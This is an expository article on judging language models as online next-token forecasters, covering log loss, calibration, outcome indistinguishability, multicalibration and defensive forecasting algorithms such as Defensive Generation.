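# Next-Token Generation as Online Forecasting: What Outcome Indistinguishability Asks of a Language Model

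## What does it mean to treat a language model as a forecaster of the next token?

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns probabilities for what comes next. People can therefore judge it much as they judge a weather forecaster, by comparing its probabilities with the text that actually followed. One standard for doing so is outcome indistinguishability, which requires, roughly, that no test from a chosen class can tell the real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random using the forecaster's own probabilities. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) introduced this standard for yes-or-no predictions about individuals, such as whether a patient will survive five years. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gave an efficient way to meet it for richer outcomes, including the next token of a text.

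### Tokens and the protocol

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short chunks of text, often a common word but sometimes a punctuation mark or a fragment of a rarer word. The vocabulary is the fixed list of every token a model can handle, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. Given any text so far, the model returns a next-token distribution, which is a list of nonnegative numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, that add up to one.

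Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to score such distributions. The same sentence can show that each forecast comes before the token it concerns. If each word counts as one token, the forecaster starts with no history and states a distribution for the first token. Then "I" appears. With "I" as its history, the forecaster states a second distribution, in which "am" and "have" probably get more weight than "really". Then "really" appears and joins the history, and so on until the text ends.

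In Farina and Perdomo's notation, the history x_t is the sequence of tokens revealed before step t, (y_1, …, y_{t−1}). The forecast μ_t is the distribution stated at step t, and y_t is the token revealed at that step. So μ_4("chocolate") is the probability that the fourth forecast gave to "chocolate". The protocol allows the tokens to come from any source, including a novelist, a faulty sensor, or someone choosing each token to make the forecaster do badly.

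A rule that gives a forecast after every possible history also fixes a probability for every possible text, as Dawid and Vovk (*Prequential probability*, 1999) point out for forecasting strategies in general. The probability of a text is the product of the one-step forecasts along it, so one-step forecasts and a probability model of whole texts are two descriptions of the same object.

### Log loss, perplexity and KL divergence

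The usual score for such forecasts is log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the revealed token, averaged over the steps. The calculation below uses made-up probabilities for the chocolate sentence.

| Step t | History x_t | Revealed token y_t | μ_t(y_t) | −ln μ_t(y_t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | I | 0.04 | 3.219 |
| 2 | I | really | 0.05 | 2.996 |
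| 3 | I really | like | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| 4 | I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.912 |

The last column adds up to 11.513, so the log loss is 11.513 / 4 = 2.878 nats per token (a nat is the unit of log loss when using natural logarithms). The four probabilities multiply to 0.00001, and the negative logarithm of that product is also 11.513. A low log loss on a text therefore means that the model gave the whole text a high probability. The sum includes only the probabilities of the tokens that came next. At step 4, the log loss would be the same however the forecaster spread the other 98% over the rest of the vocabulary.

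Perplexity is the exponential of log loss, here e^2.878, or about 17.8. A forecaster that always spread its probability evenly over 18 tokens, including the one that came next, would get about the same score.

The same quantity also matters in data compression. With logarithms to base 2, the total for the sentence is 16.6 bits. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains that standard coding methods can compress a long text to within a couple of bits of its total, provided the reader of the file has the same model. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, therefore treats training a predictor and training a compressor as the same thing. Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, also proposes using perplexity to compare AI developers' models.

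Such comparisons need care because the score depends on the data and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, as Mowshowitz (2026) warns in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Suppose a second tokenizer treats "really like" in the chocolate sentence as a single token, and a model gives that token a probability of 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. The sentence is exactly as probable as before, but the same 11.513 nats are now averaged over three tokens instead of four. Log loss rises to 3.838 and perplexity to 46, although the forecasts are no worse. The published loss figures are also limited because they describe models at an early stage. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss measures the raw text predictor and does not depend on the reinforcement learning that later turns it into an assistant.

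Is 2.878 a good score? The number alone can't settle that, because some text is simply hard to predict. KL divergence separates the two causes of loss. Suppose the next token really did come from some distribution q. Then the expected log loss of a forecast μ is the loss that q itself would incur, plus an extra amount:

KL(q‖μ) = Σ_y q(y) · ln( q(y) / μ(y) ).

Suppose the source q gives "chocolate" and "tea" probability 0.5 each, while the forecast gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Forecasting with q would give an average log loss of 0.693 nats, while the actual forecast gives 0.916. The difference, 0.223, is the KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the forecast and source agree. Computing it requires q, which nobody knows for ordinary text.

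### Calibration

Calibration can be defined without q. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, uses the example of rain. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rained on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and if the other stated probabilities also match how often it rained. Real forecasters can achieve this. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) reproduces the record of a Chicago weather forecaster whose stated probabilities matched the observed frequencies well over 2,820 twelve-hour forecasts issued between 1972 and 1976.

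If there are 10,000 steps at which a model gave the token "the" a probability of about 0.3, "the" should appear at about 3,000 of them. Equivalently, the average of 1{y_t = "the"} − μ_t("the") over those steps should be close to zero, where 1{…} is one if the statement in braces is true and zero otherwise. The steps are grouped only by this probability, so their histories may be unrelated, with one from a recipe and another from a lease.

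Calibration is a weak requirement. Dawid observes that a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every day is calibrated. Similarly, if one token in twenty is "the", a model that gives it probability 0.05 at every step passes the check for "the", even if it has learned nothing about where the word occurs.

### A long history occurs only once

Counting can show what usually follows a very short history, such as the words "of the", because it occurs so often. It can't support the stronger requirement that μ_t match the true probability of each token after each particular history. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible histories of just ten tokens, and most real histories are much longer. *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning* (Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth, 2026) gives the example of predicting the next token after fifty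 pages of text. No two existing texts share the same fifty pages, so there is only one continuation to observe, which is not enough to estimate a frequency.

One could shorten the history until it repeats. In a large collection of text, it is easy to count how often "chocolate" follows "like", "really like", or, in food blogs, "I really like". These frequencies will differ, and nothing in the data makes any one of them the true probability for the sentence at hand. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The problem also arises in weather forecasting. Dawid doubted in 1982 that anyone could pick out a set of days identical in all relevant respects, or that two forecasters would agree on the set.

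Another way out is to assume that true probabilities exist without claiming to observe them. Dwork and colleagues consider this picture, in which Nature assigns each case its own probability and then draws the outcome. They reply that we can't tell from the outcomes alone whether Nature's probabilities are fractions or only zeros and ones. For example, when a model is halfway through a printed novel, the next word is already on the page, and in that sense its probability is one. A forecast of 0.02 for that word can still be sensible for someone who has read only the first half.

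In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) reviewed the main philosophical accounts of probability and found none that makes single-case probability unproblematic. The most promising approach he considered starts from individual probabilities and works out what they imply for frequencies in groups. It leads to essentially unique values, but only relative to a stated body of information, and typically no one can compute them. I think this rules out "matches the true next-token probability" as a working standard for language models, whatever one's view of what probability is.

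### Judging the record alone

We are left with a record of the forecasts that someone made and the tokens that then appeared. In the 1980s, Dawid built an approach to statistics on this kind of record and called it "prequential", a name explained in *Prequential Analysis* as a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". Under its central rule, which Dawid and Vovk call the weak prequential principle, any criterion for judging a forecaster should depend only on the forecasts actually issued and the outcomes observed, not on the rest of the forecaster's strategy.

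Log loss and calibration both satisfy the rule. Dawid and Vovk also describe a criterion that violates it by comparing outcomes with the forecaster's marginal probabilities. In the chocolate sentence, the marginal probability is the chance the forecaster gave, before seeing any tokens, that the fourth would be "chocolate". That probability depends on its forecasts after "You never eat" and every other three-token opening that did not occur. Two forecasters could therefore issue identical forecasts on the real sentence and still be judged differently.

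In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid calls the principle of judging forecasts by the record alone rather vague, but adds that it is unavoidable in game-like settings with no assumed source, since there is nothing else to compare the forecasts with. Forecasting arbitrary text is such a setting. Anyone who has a language model, though, can run it on histories that never occurred or inspect its internals, which they can't do with a weather forecaster. Dwork and colleagues allow for auditors with that kind of access. Judging a language model by its record alone is therefore partly a choice. It gives a verdict that applies to any forecaster, however it works inside, but ignores evidence that is sometimes available.

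A good record on past text also doesn't guarantee good forecasts on the next text. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) illustrates this with a basketball player's free throws. Anyone can compute the past success rate, but using it to predict the next throw requires assuming that the future will resemble the past, and no statistic of past throws can establish that.

### Scoring, training and generating

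In scoring, the model forecasts text that someone else has written. The history at each step contains the real tokens, however poor the earlier forecasts were. If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.02 and "it" 0.2, the fifth history still ends in "chocolate". For the score to measure forecasting, the text must also be new to the model, because a model that has memorised a novel will get a tiny log loss on it. Prequential analysis avoids this problem because no observation ever contributes to its own forecast, as Dawid's tutorial stresses.

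Training also uses text written by other people, but it changes the model. In the training loop Greene describes, the model starts with random weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) and predicts each token of a sequence from the tokens before it. The training procedure then computes the loss and adjusts the weights to make the sequence more probable. Raschka notes that the targets are the input text shifted by one token. If training passes over the same text twice, the second round of forecasts comes from weights already adjusted to that text. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* lists predicting each outcome exactly once as a condition of the prequential approach, and a second pass breaks that condition.

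Free-running generation has no revealed token. The program samples a token from μ_t, adds it to the history and repeats. Checking those tokens against the forecasts would be pointless, because they were sampled from the forecasts. Similarly, a forecaster who could make it rain on exactly 30% of the days marked 30% would have an excellent record without knowing anything about the weather. The history also fills up with the model's own output, so small errors may build up until the text no longer resembles anything a person would write. A chatbot's history usually contains both the user's words and the model's.

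A deployed model's weights usually stay fixed, so its forecast is a fixed function of the history. The model can still adapt as the history grows, since a surname on page one can raise the probability of the same surname on page fifty. But it has no built-in step that compares its past forecasts with the outcomes and corrects the next one, though someone could add such a step from outside. A weather forecaster can make this kind of correction. If she learns that it rained on only 20 of the last 100 days she marked 30%, she can start saying 20%.

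## What does outcome indistinguishability require of the forecasts?

Outcome indistinguishability allows many tests besides those used for calibration. A test might count how often "the" follows "of", or how often a sentence ends after a number. The test distinguishes real outcomes from outcomes drawn from the forecasts if its average differs noticeably between the two.

### The definition for yes-or-no outcomes

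Dwork and colleagues start with a population of individuals, such as cancer patients, and a predictor that gives each individual i a probability p̃_i of a "yes" outcome, such as surviving five years. They compare two ways of producing a patient and an outcome. In the first, someone draws a patient at random and looks up what really happened, o_i. In the second, someone draws a patient in the same way but replaces the real outcome with a simulated one, õ_i, which is "yes" with probability p̃_i. A test A takes the patient's file and the outcome and returns 0 or 1. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests, with tolerance ε, if every test A in the class satisfies

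−ε ≤ Pr[A(i, o_i; p̃) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ_i; p̃) = 1] ≤ ε.

The p̃ after the semicolon stands for whatever the test may use of the predictor itself.

For example, a test could return 1 for smokers who survive. If surviving smokers make up 10% of the real draws, they must also make up about 10% of the simulated ones. Too many 1s count against the predictor as much as too few, so a 1 doesn't mean that the predictor has passed. Dwork and colleagues contrast this with an older literature on forecasting, in which the forecaster either passes or fails a test and tries to pass as often as possible.

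They also considered a stricter standard, which compares the predictor's probabilities directly with Nature's, but found it too strict to be useful. When Nature's probabilities are all close to zero or one, a single simple test is enough to force the predictor to nearly match them.

Forecasts can be outcome indistinguishable without being close to the true probabilities. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient test can tell from the files which are which. A predictor that gives everyone 0.5 then passes every efficient test, although it is off by 0.5 for every patient. Rothblum accepts in *Indistinguishable Predictions and Multi-Group Fair Learning* that one can learn an incorrect model that no efficient inspection can refute.

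### How much of the predictor a test may use

Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that has one of four levels of access to the survival predictor it audits. Each level in the table includes everything in the rows above it, and the last column gives the counterpart for a language model.

| Level | What the board may use | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| No access | A patient's file and an outcome | A history and a next token |
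| Sample access | The prediction for that patient | The forecast after that history |
| Oracle access | Predictions for any other patients | Forecasts after any other histories, such as the same text with one name changed |
| Code access | The program itself | The weights and the code |

Sample access doesn't require a very complicated predictor. If circuits of size s can compute the tests, a predictor of size about s/ε² can satisfy all of them, however complicated Nature is. Oracle access calls for a much larger predictor. If each test can query the predictor q times, the predictor that Dwork and colleagues construct has size s · q^O(1/ε²), which grows exponentially as the tolerance ε shrinks.

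They also give evidence that a computational burden of this kind is unavoidable. Their argument uses tests that check the predictor's answers to hard questions against its answers to slightly easier ones. Such a test can check a computation that would take it far too long to do alone. The evidence depends on an assumption about how hard it is to count cliques, groups of points in a network that all connect to one another.

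The extra power comes from asking questions after seeing the case. If the board had to ask all its questions beforehand and could keep only a short summary of the answers, its tests would be no more powerful than a larger class of sample-access tests, with one version of each test for every possible summary.

Farina and Perdomo use sample access, so their tests on text depend on the history, the forecast and the token, but not on what the forecast would have been after a different history. This keeps the tests close to Dawid's principle of judging forecasters by their records.

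### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

The two weaker levels correspond to multiaccuracy and multicalibration, conditions that Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum proposed in 2018 for making predictions fair to different groups of people. Multiaccuracy requires the average prediction to match the frequency of "yes" outcomes within every group in a collection, up to an error α. The groups may overlap, as smokers and women over sixty do. Multicalibration also requires the predictions to be calibrated within each group.

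Dwork and colleagues prove that no-access tests can enforce multiaccuracy. For any group, they take the test that returns 1 when the patient belongs to the group and the outcome is "yes". The gap on this test is the group's share of the population multiplied by the error of the average prediction within the group. Therefore

error within the group = gap / group's share of the population.

Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 in a group that makes up 4% of the population requires a gap of at most 0.002. The converse also holds. Every no-access test defines two groups, the patients for whom it returns 1 on a "yes" and those for whom it returns 1 on a "no". If the average prediction is accurate to within ε/2 in both groups, the gap is at most ε.

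A predictor can satisfy multiaccuracy and still make bad predictions. Suppose every patient has a 50% chance of survival, and a predictor tosses a coin to assign each patient a survival probability of 0 or 1. In every simple group, the average prediction is about 50%, which matches the survival rate. Multicalibration rules this predictor out because about half the patients with a prediction of 1 die.

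A test can detect that only if it has access to the prediction, so multicalibration corresponds to sample access. The proof rounds the predictions to m values and uses a separate test for each combination of a group and a value. Some of these slices are very small, so the tests need a tolerance of α²γ/m, where γ is the share of the smallest group. With α = 0.05, m = 20 and γ = 0.04, the tolerance is 0.000005, which is 10,000 times smaller than α. Conversely, multicalibration with an error of ε/4 gives a gap of at most ε. Each condition therefore implies the other, but only for suitable groups, tests and tolerances.

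How strict multicalibration is depends on which groups it covers. Jessica, on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, places it between calibration over the whole population and calibration for every possible combination of characteristics. Some medical researchers dismiss the latter as utopian. For text, it would mean calibration after every possible history.

### From yes or no to a whole vocabulary

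*Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extended the definition to outcomes with many possible values. In its strongest version, generative outcome indistinguishability, the model produces a complete probability distribution for each case. The simulated outcome is drawn from that distribution, and the test has access to all of it. A language model already produces its forecasts in this form.

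The same paper also considers predictors that state only a few statistics, such as a mean and a variance. A group's record can't directly check the stated variances, because the average of correct individual variances may not equal the variance of the group. Suppose every patient in one ward stays two days and every patient in another stays six. The variance is zero in each ward, but if the wards are equally large, the variance of their pooled records is four. The paper shows that a predictor can even state a variance of zero everywhere and pass every test that ignores the predicted mean.

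Token probabilities don't have this problem. If "the" has probability 0.2 at one step and 0.4 at another, the expected number of occurrences over the two steps is 0.6. Over many such steps, we can compare the expected total with the actual count.

### The online definition

The definitions so far assume that cases come from a fixed distribution. *From Fairness to Infinity* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption for yes-or-no outcomes. Its motivating problem is to predict which members of a professional network will connect while the network keeps changing, partly because the platform uses the predictions to recommend connections. Text generation is similar because each new token changes the history.

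Farina and Perdomo's online definition covers outcomes with many values as well. For a test f and a text of T tokens, the indistinguishability gap is

OIGap_T(f) = | Σ_t E[f(x_t, μ_t, y_t)] − Σ_t E[f(x_t, μ_t, ỹ_t)] |,

where both sums run from t = 1 to T and ỹ_t is a token sampled from μ_t. The expectations also cover any randomness the forecaster uses in choosing its forecast. The forecaster satisfies the definition if, for every f in the class, the gap grows more slowly than T whatever the tokens are. The average gap, OIGap_T(f)/T, then shrinks towards zero.

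A test might give 1 to food words and 0 to all other tokens. In "I really like chocolate", the token revealed at step 4 scores 1. If the forecast gave food words a total probability of 0.15, the expected score of a sampled token is 0.15, and the step adds 0.85 to the difference. A step where no food word appears subtracts the probability the forecast gave to food words. The absolute value is taken only after the last step, so these errors can cancel. The expected score can be computed exactly from the forecast, without sampling any tokens.

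The sampled token is never added to the history. If the real token at step 4 is "chocolate" and the sampled one is "tea", the history at step 5 still ends in "chocolate". The definition therefore compares single tokens after real histories, whereas free-running generation adds each sampled token to the history. Extending the comparison to whole generated texts would need a further argument, like the one based on Yao's next-bit test for random bits.

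The class of tests also cannot include every function of the history and the next token. Each history within a text is different, so one such function gives 1 to the token that actually comes next and 0 to every other token. On a text of T tokens, the revealed tokens would score T in total, while the expected score of the sampled tokens would be only the sum of the probabilities μ_t(y_t). A forecaster could pass this test only by giving almost every revealed token a probability close to 1.

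### Every test is a weighted sum of forecast errors

With a finite vocabulary, the gap has a simple form. The one-hot vector y_t represents the revealed token, with a 1 in that token's position and 0s everywhere else. Once the history and forecast are fixed, a test is a list of scores, h(x_t, μ_t), with one score for each token.

The score of the revealed token is h(x_t, μ_t) · y_t, where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The expected score of a sampled token is h(x_t, μ_t) · μ_t. Subtracting one from the other gives, for a forecaster that uses no randomness,

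OIGap_T(f) = | Σ_t h(x_t, μ_t) · (y_t − μ_t) |.

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "the", "a" and "it", with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a test scores them 2, 0 and −1. If "a" appears, the forecast error y_t − μ_t is (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2). Multiplying each entry by its token's score and adding the results gives −1 + 0 + 0.2 = −0.8. This equals the revealed token's score, 0, minus the expected score of a sampled token, 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

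Every test is linear in the one-hot token in this sense, but it can depend on the history in any way. For example, the scores could come from a neural network that classifies the text as a lease or not. With yes-or-no outcomes there are only two scores, and Dwork, Hays and colleagues show that only their difference matters. Each step then contributes the forecast error multiplied by that difference.

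Online multicalibration, as Farina and Perdomo call it, requires this weighted sum of errors to grow more slowly than T for every h in a class. An h can pick out a group of steps. Suppose it gives "the" a score of 1 when the history comes from a recipe and the forecast for "the" is between 0.25 and 0.35, and all other scores are 0. The sum is then the number of times "the" appeared at those steps minus the number expected from the forecasts.

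A stricter version of calibration would group the steps by forecast and add up the groups' absolute errors, so that errors in different groups couldn't cancel. Farina and Perdomo point out that the number of steps needed to reach an average error of ε in this version can grow like the vocabulary size raised to a power of 1/ε. Their own version needs on the order of 1/ε² steps for rich classes of tests.

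### How large a gap chance produces

Even a forecaster who stated the true probabilities would usually have a gap. If each token really came from μ_t, each step's contribution would average zero, whatever had happened before. Contributions from different steps would then be uncorrelated, so their variances would add. If no single variance exceeds v, the standard deviation of the total is at most √(vT). The gap is then typically of order √T, and the average gap per step is of order 1/√T.

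For example, if "the" has probability 0.06 at every step, each step contributes a variance of 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564. Over 1,000 tokens, the number of occurrences has a standard deviation of about 7.5. Over a million tokens, the standard deviation is about 237, but only 0.00024 per token.

Farina and Perdomo's algorithm matches this √T rate on tokens from any source, and they cite Vovk (2007) for a proof that the rate is the best possible for the problem as a whole. But on a single test, a bad forecaster can do better than one who states the true probabilities. If "the" never occurs twice in a row in some text, a forecaster could give it probability one immediately after each occurrence and zero at all other steps. These forecasts would add up to within one of the number of times "the" occurs, but they would be wrong every time it appeared and every time they predicted it.

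### An error that averaging hides

Suppose a forecaster gives "the" a probability of 0.06 at every step of a 1,000-token text, and the word occurs exactly 60 times. The frequency test finds no gap. Now suppose "of" occurs 40 times, and "the" comes next 12 times. The forecasts implied an expected count of only 40 × 0.06 = 2.4.

| Steps | Number of steps | "the" expected | "the" observed | Gap | Standard deviation | Average gap |
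|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 7.5 | 0 |
| After "of" | 40 | 2.4 | 12 | 9.6 | 1.5 | 0.0096 |
| All others | 960 | 57.6 | 48 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 0.0096 |

The gap after "of" is about 6.4 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. An opposite error at the other steps, only 1.3 standard deviations in size, cancels it in the overall count. Yet the average gap for the "of" test is just 0.0096, because the average is taken over all 1,000 steps, including the 960 to which the test gives no weight. These forecasts would pass a standard that allowed an average gap of 0.01.

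Dividing the average gap by the frequency of "of" gives the error within that context, as in the proof about multiaccuracy. The result is 0.0096 / 0.04 = 0.24, which is the difference between the forecast of 0.06 and the observed frequency of 0.30. The average gap can therefore be small even when the error in a rare context is large, and for a given gap, the rarer the context, the larger the error can be.

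The guarantee becomes more informative as the text gets longer, but slowly. Suppose the total gap over T tokens is guaranteed to be at most √T on every test of this kind. To ensure that the error after "of" is no more than 0.05, the average gap must be at most 0.002, which takes 250,000 tokens. For a phrase that occurs once in 100,000 tokens, the same calculation gives four trillion tokens. The phrase would have occurred 40 million times by then, and simple counting could have revealed the error much sooner.

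One remedy, as in the table, is to compare each test's gap with its standard deviation, which can be computed from the forecasts alone. This makes the error after "of" obvious, although anyone who runs thousands of tests should expect a few large deviations by chance.

Another remedy is to combine many rare cases in one test. Suppose a forecaster faces tosses of a fair coin and picks each forecast at random from 100 values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each value comes up at about 1% of the steps, so a test limited to one value has an average gap of no more than about 0.005. Dwork and colleagues use such a predictor to explain why their definition of multicalibration limits the error within each slice, rather than the slice's contribution to the overall average. The online definition has no such limit, but a test that weights each error by 0.5 minus the forecast can still detect this forecaster's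 errors, because it combines all 100 slices and has an average gap of about 0.083.

### Tests that read the forecast

The "of" test depends only on the history and the token. Other tests of this type could check whether closing quotation marks appear often enough while a quotation is open, or whether a surname recurs as often as forecast once it has appeared. Farina and Perdomo's language example also uses tests of this type. In it, a frozen Transformer or BERT model turns the history into a list of numbers, and each token's score is a weighted sum of those numbers.

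A test that also depends on the forecast can select steps by their forecast probabilities. For example, it could select all the steps where some token had a probability above 0.9 and check how often that token came next. Restricting this test to legal documents would add a condition on the history. Another such test scores each token by its log loss, −ln μ_t(y). The gap is then the difference between the log loss on the real text and the log loss expected if the forecasts were right.

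Some errors can be detected only by a test that reads the forecast. Take a text of 100,000 tokens in which "of" occurs 4,000 times and "the" follows it 30% of the time, with no pattern that anyone could use. After each "of", a forecaster tosses a coin and gives "the" a probability of either 0.1 or 0.5. These average 0.3, so the "of" test detects no error. Nor can any other test that reads only the history and the token, because the coin tosses don't affect the text. A test that also reads the forecast can detect the error, because at the roughly 2,000 steps with a forecast of 0.5, "the" appears about 600 times instead of the expected 1,000.

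In most language models, the forecast is a deterministic function of the history once the weights are fixed. A test that read only the history could in principle recompute the forecast, but it would have to contain the language model or something equivalent. Simple classes of tests don't, so a simple test that reads the forecast can find errors it would otherwise miss. Farina and Perdomo make a similar point about rainfall forecasts, where correct averages given the weather data don't guarantee that errors are unrelated to the forecasts. For finite vocabularies, their definition lets the tests read the probability of every token.

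## How can a forecaster pass the tests on any text at all?

The forecaster can pass the tests without understanding the text by keeping a running total of its past errors and choosing each forecast so that the total can't grow much, whichever token comes next. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) introduced this method for yes-or-no outcomes, and Farina and Perdomo later found an efficient version for a whole vocabulary.

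### Repeating the last bit

Perdomo and Recht explain the method with a sequence of bits, such as a basketball player's hits (1) and misses (0). Before each bit y_t, the forecaster states a probability p_t that it will be 1. There is a single test, which compares the number of 1s with the sum of the forecasts. Let M_t be the total error so far, (y_1 − p_1) + … + (y_t − p_t). Its square changes at each step as follows:

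M_t² = M_{t−1}² + 2·M_{t−1}·(y_t − p_t) + (y_t − p_t)².

The last term is never more than 1, so the square can grow quickly only through the middle term, the cross term, and the forecaster can control its sign. If M_{t−1} is positive, the number of 1s so far exceeds the sum of the forecasts. A forecast of 1 then makes y_t − p_t either 0 or −1, so the cross term is zero or negative whichever bit comes next. If M_{t−1} is negative, a forecast of 0 also keeps the cross term at or below zero, and if M_{t−1} is zero, the cross term is zero for any forecast. The square therefore grows by at most 1 per step. After T steps, the total error is at most √T and the average error at most 1/√T, for every possible sequence of bits.

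In practice this rule does far better than √T. Suppose the first forecast is 1/2, as in an example by Vovk, in *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution*. If the first bit is 1, the total error is +1/2, so the next forecast is 1. Another 1 leaves the total at +1/2. A 0 brings it to −1/2, and the next forecast is 0. At every step after the first, the rule simply repeats the last bit, and the total error is always exactly 1/2 in size. Perdomo and Recht start from a forecast of 0 instead and arrive at the same rule, with a total error of at most 1. (The rule as they print it forecasts 1 when the total is zero, which breaks the pattern. Forecasting 0 in that case restores it.)

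On the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, …, every forecast after the first is wrong, yet the average error after T steps is only 1/(2T). Perdomo and Recht point out that no algorithm can guarantee a smaller error, because the last bit appears after the last forecast. They also stress that they derived the rule from the scoring formula alone, even though it looks like a bet that the future will resemble the present.

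### One account for many tests

To handle more tests, the forecaster needs a feature map Φ(x, p), which turns the history and the forecast into a list of numbers. The account becomes a vector with one entry per feature. At each step the forecaster adds Φ(x_t, p_t)·(y_t − p_t) to it. The squared length of this vector grows in the same way as before:

‖M_t‖² = ‖M_{t−1}‖² + 2·S_t(p_t)·(y_t − p_t) + ‖Φ(x_t, p_t)‖²·(y_t − p_t)²,

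where S_t(p) = Φ(x_t, p) · M_{t−1}. The number S_t(p) is large when 1s have come up more often than forecast at earlier steps with features like the present ones.

The forecaster again needs a cross term that is never positive. If S_t(1) is zero or more, a forecast of 1 works. If S_t(0) is zero or less, a forecast of 0 works. Otherwise S_t is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so if it is continuous, it equals zero somewhere in between. A binary search finds that point, and using it as the forecast makes the cross term zero whichever bit comes next.

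For example, let the features be a constant and the forecast itself, Φ = (1, p). Suppose a forecaster takes over someone else's record, in which a 1 appeared 7 times after a forecast of 0, a 0 appeared 5 times after a forecast of 1, and all other forecasts were exactly right. The first entry of the account is 7 − 5 = 2. The second is the sum of the errors weighted by their forecasts, which is −5. So S(p) = 2 − 5p, which is zero at p = 0.4. The squared length of the account is 29, and the table gives its value after the next bit for three possible forecasts.

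| Forecast | If the next bit is 1 | If the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 29.42 | 29.19 |
| 1 | 29 | 37 |

A forecast of 0 or 1 does slightly better than 0.4 if it is right, but produces a much larger increase if it is wrong. The forecast of 0.4 limits the increase in both cases.

If the feature vector is never longer than B, the account M_T is never longer than B√T. A test that is a weighted sum of the features, with weights v, has a gap of |v · M_T|, which is at most ‖v‖ times the length of M_T. So the gap is at most ‖v‖·B·√T for all such tests at once, even though there are infinitely many.

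Vovk, Takemura and Shafer describe the same procedure as a betting game. A gambler who doubts the forecasts announces a stake S(p) for every possible forecast p, and the forecaster then chooses p. After the bit y appears, the gambler's capital changes by S(p)·(y − p). If S is continuous, the forecaster can always choose a p at which the gambler makes no money.

Vovk also proved that no forecaster can improve on the √T rate in general. At each step, whoever chooses the bits can pick one that adds at least p(1 − p)·‖Φ‖² to the account's squared length. If the forecasts stay near 1/2 and the features have length 1, the account's length after T steps is at least about half of √T. This bound doesn't limit the last-bit rule, because that rule forecasts 0 or 1, which makes p(1 − p) zero.

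### Tests that jump

The binary search relies on continuity, and some natural tests aren't continuous, such as one that selects all the steps with a forecast of at least 0.5. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer discuss a counterexample that Dawid published in 1985, in which the source produces a 1 if the forecast is below 0.5 and a 0 otherwise. Against this source, no forecaster who states one definite probability at a time can pass a test that splits the steps at 0.5.

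Continuous tests can't separate 0.4999 from 0.5 so sharply. Against this source, defensive forecasts move towards 0.5 and pass them all. To pass the sharper tests as well, the forecaster needs some randomness. Suppose the account gives S(p) = 1 for forecasts below 0.5 and −1 for the rest. No single forecast makes the cross term zero or less for both bits. But if the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 0.499 and 0.5, the expected value of S(p)·(y − p) is only 0.0005, whichever bit the source picks before seeing the toss. Dwork, Hays and colleagues use a small amount of randomness to handle tests that depend discontinuously on the forecast. With more than two outcomes, a forecaster may need to choose among more candidates, but *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) shows that it never needs more candidates than there are possible outcomes.

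### Defensive Generation, step by step

Farina and Perdomo's algorithm, Defensive Generation, applies these ideas to next-token forecasts. The forecast μ_t is now a list of probabilities, so both it and the forecast error y_t − μ_t have one entry per token. In the simplest setting, the account is a table with a row for each feature and a column for each token. Each entry is the sum of that token's forecast errors so far, with the error at each step weighted by the feature's value at that step. For each new token, the algorithm does the following.

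1. Read the history x_t.
2. For any candidate forecast μ, use the account to compute S_t(μ), a list with one score per token. A high score means that the token has appeared more often than forecast at steps like this one.
3. Find a probability distribution D_t over candidate forecasts for which the expected value of S_t(μ)·(y − μ) is at most a small tolerance ε_t, for every token y that might come next.
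4. Draw a forecast μ_t from D_t and state it.
5. Read the revealed token and add the new error to the account, averaged over D_t.

Step 3 is the difficult one. Its condition is an "expected variational inequality", which allows a random choice among several forecasts. An ordinary variational inequality would require a single forecast that satisfies the condition for every y. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* proved, for vector-valued outcomes in general, that such a forecast always exists when the scores are continuous, but it can be hard to compute. With one bit, a binary search is enough. In many dimensions, Farina and Perdomo note, the general problem includes computing Nash equilibria of two-player games, which has no known efficient algorithm. Allowing the random choice makes the problem tractable. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition*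 (2025) draws the same contrast, and both papers credit the fast method for the expected version to Zhang and colleagues.

Farina and Perdomo describe two ways to carry out step 3. The simpler one starts with any candidate forecast, computes its scores, and moves some probability towards the tokens with high scores to get the next candidate. It repeats this many times, then draws one of the candidates uniformly at random. Standard results on gradient methods guarantee that, averaged over the candidates, S_t(μ)·(y − μ) is small for every y. At step t the method needs about t² candidates, because the scores can grow in proportion to the length of the text.

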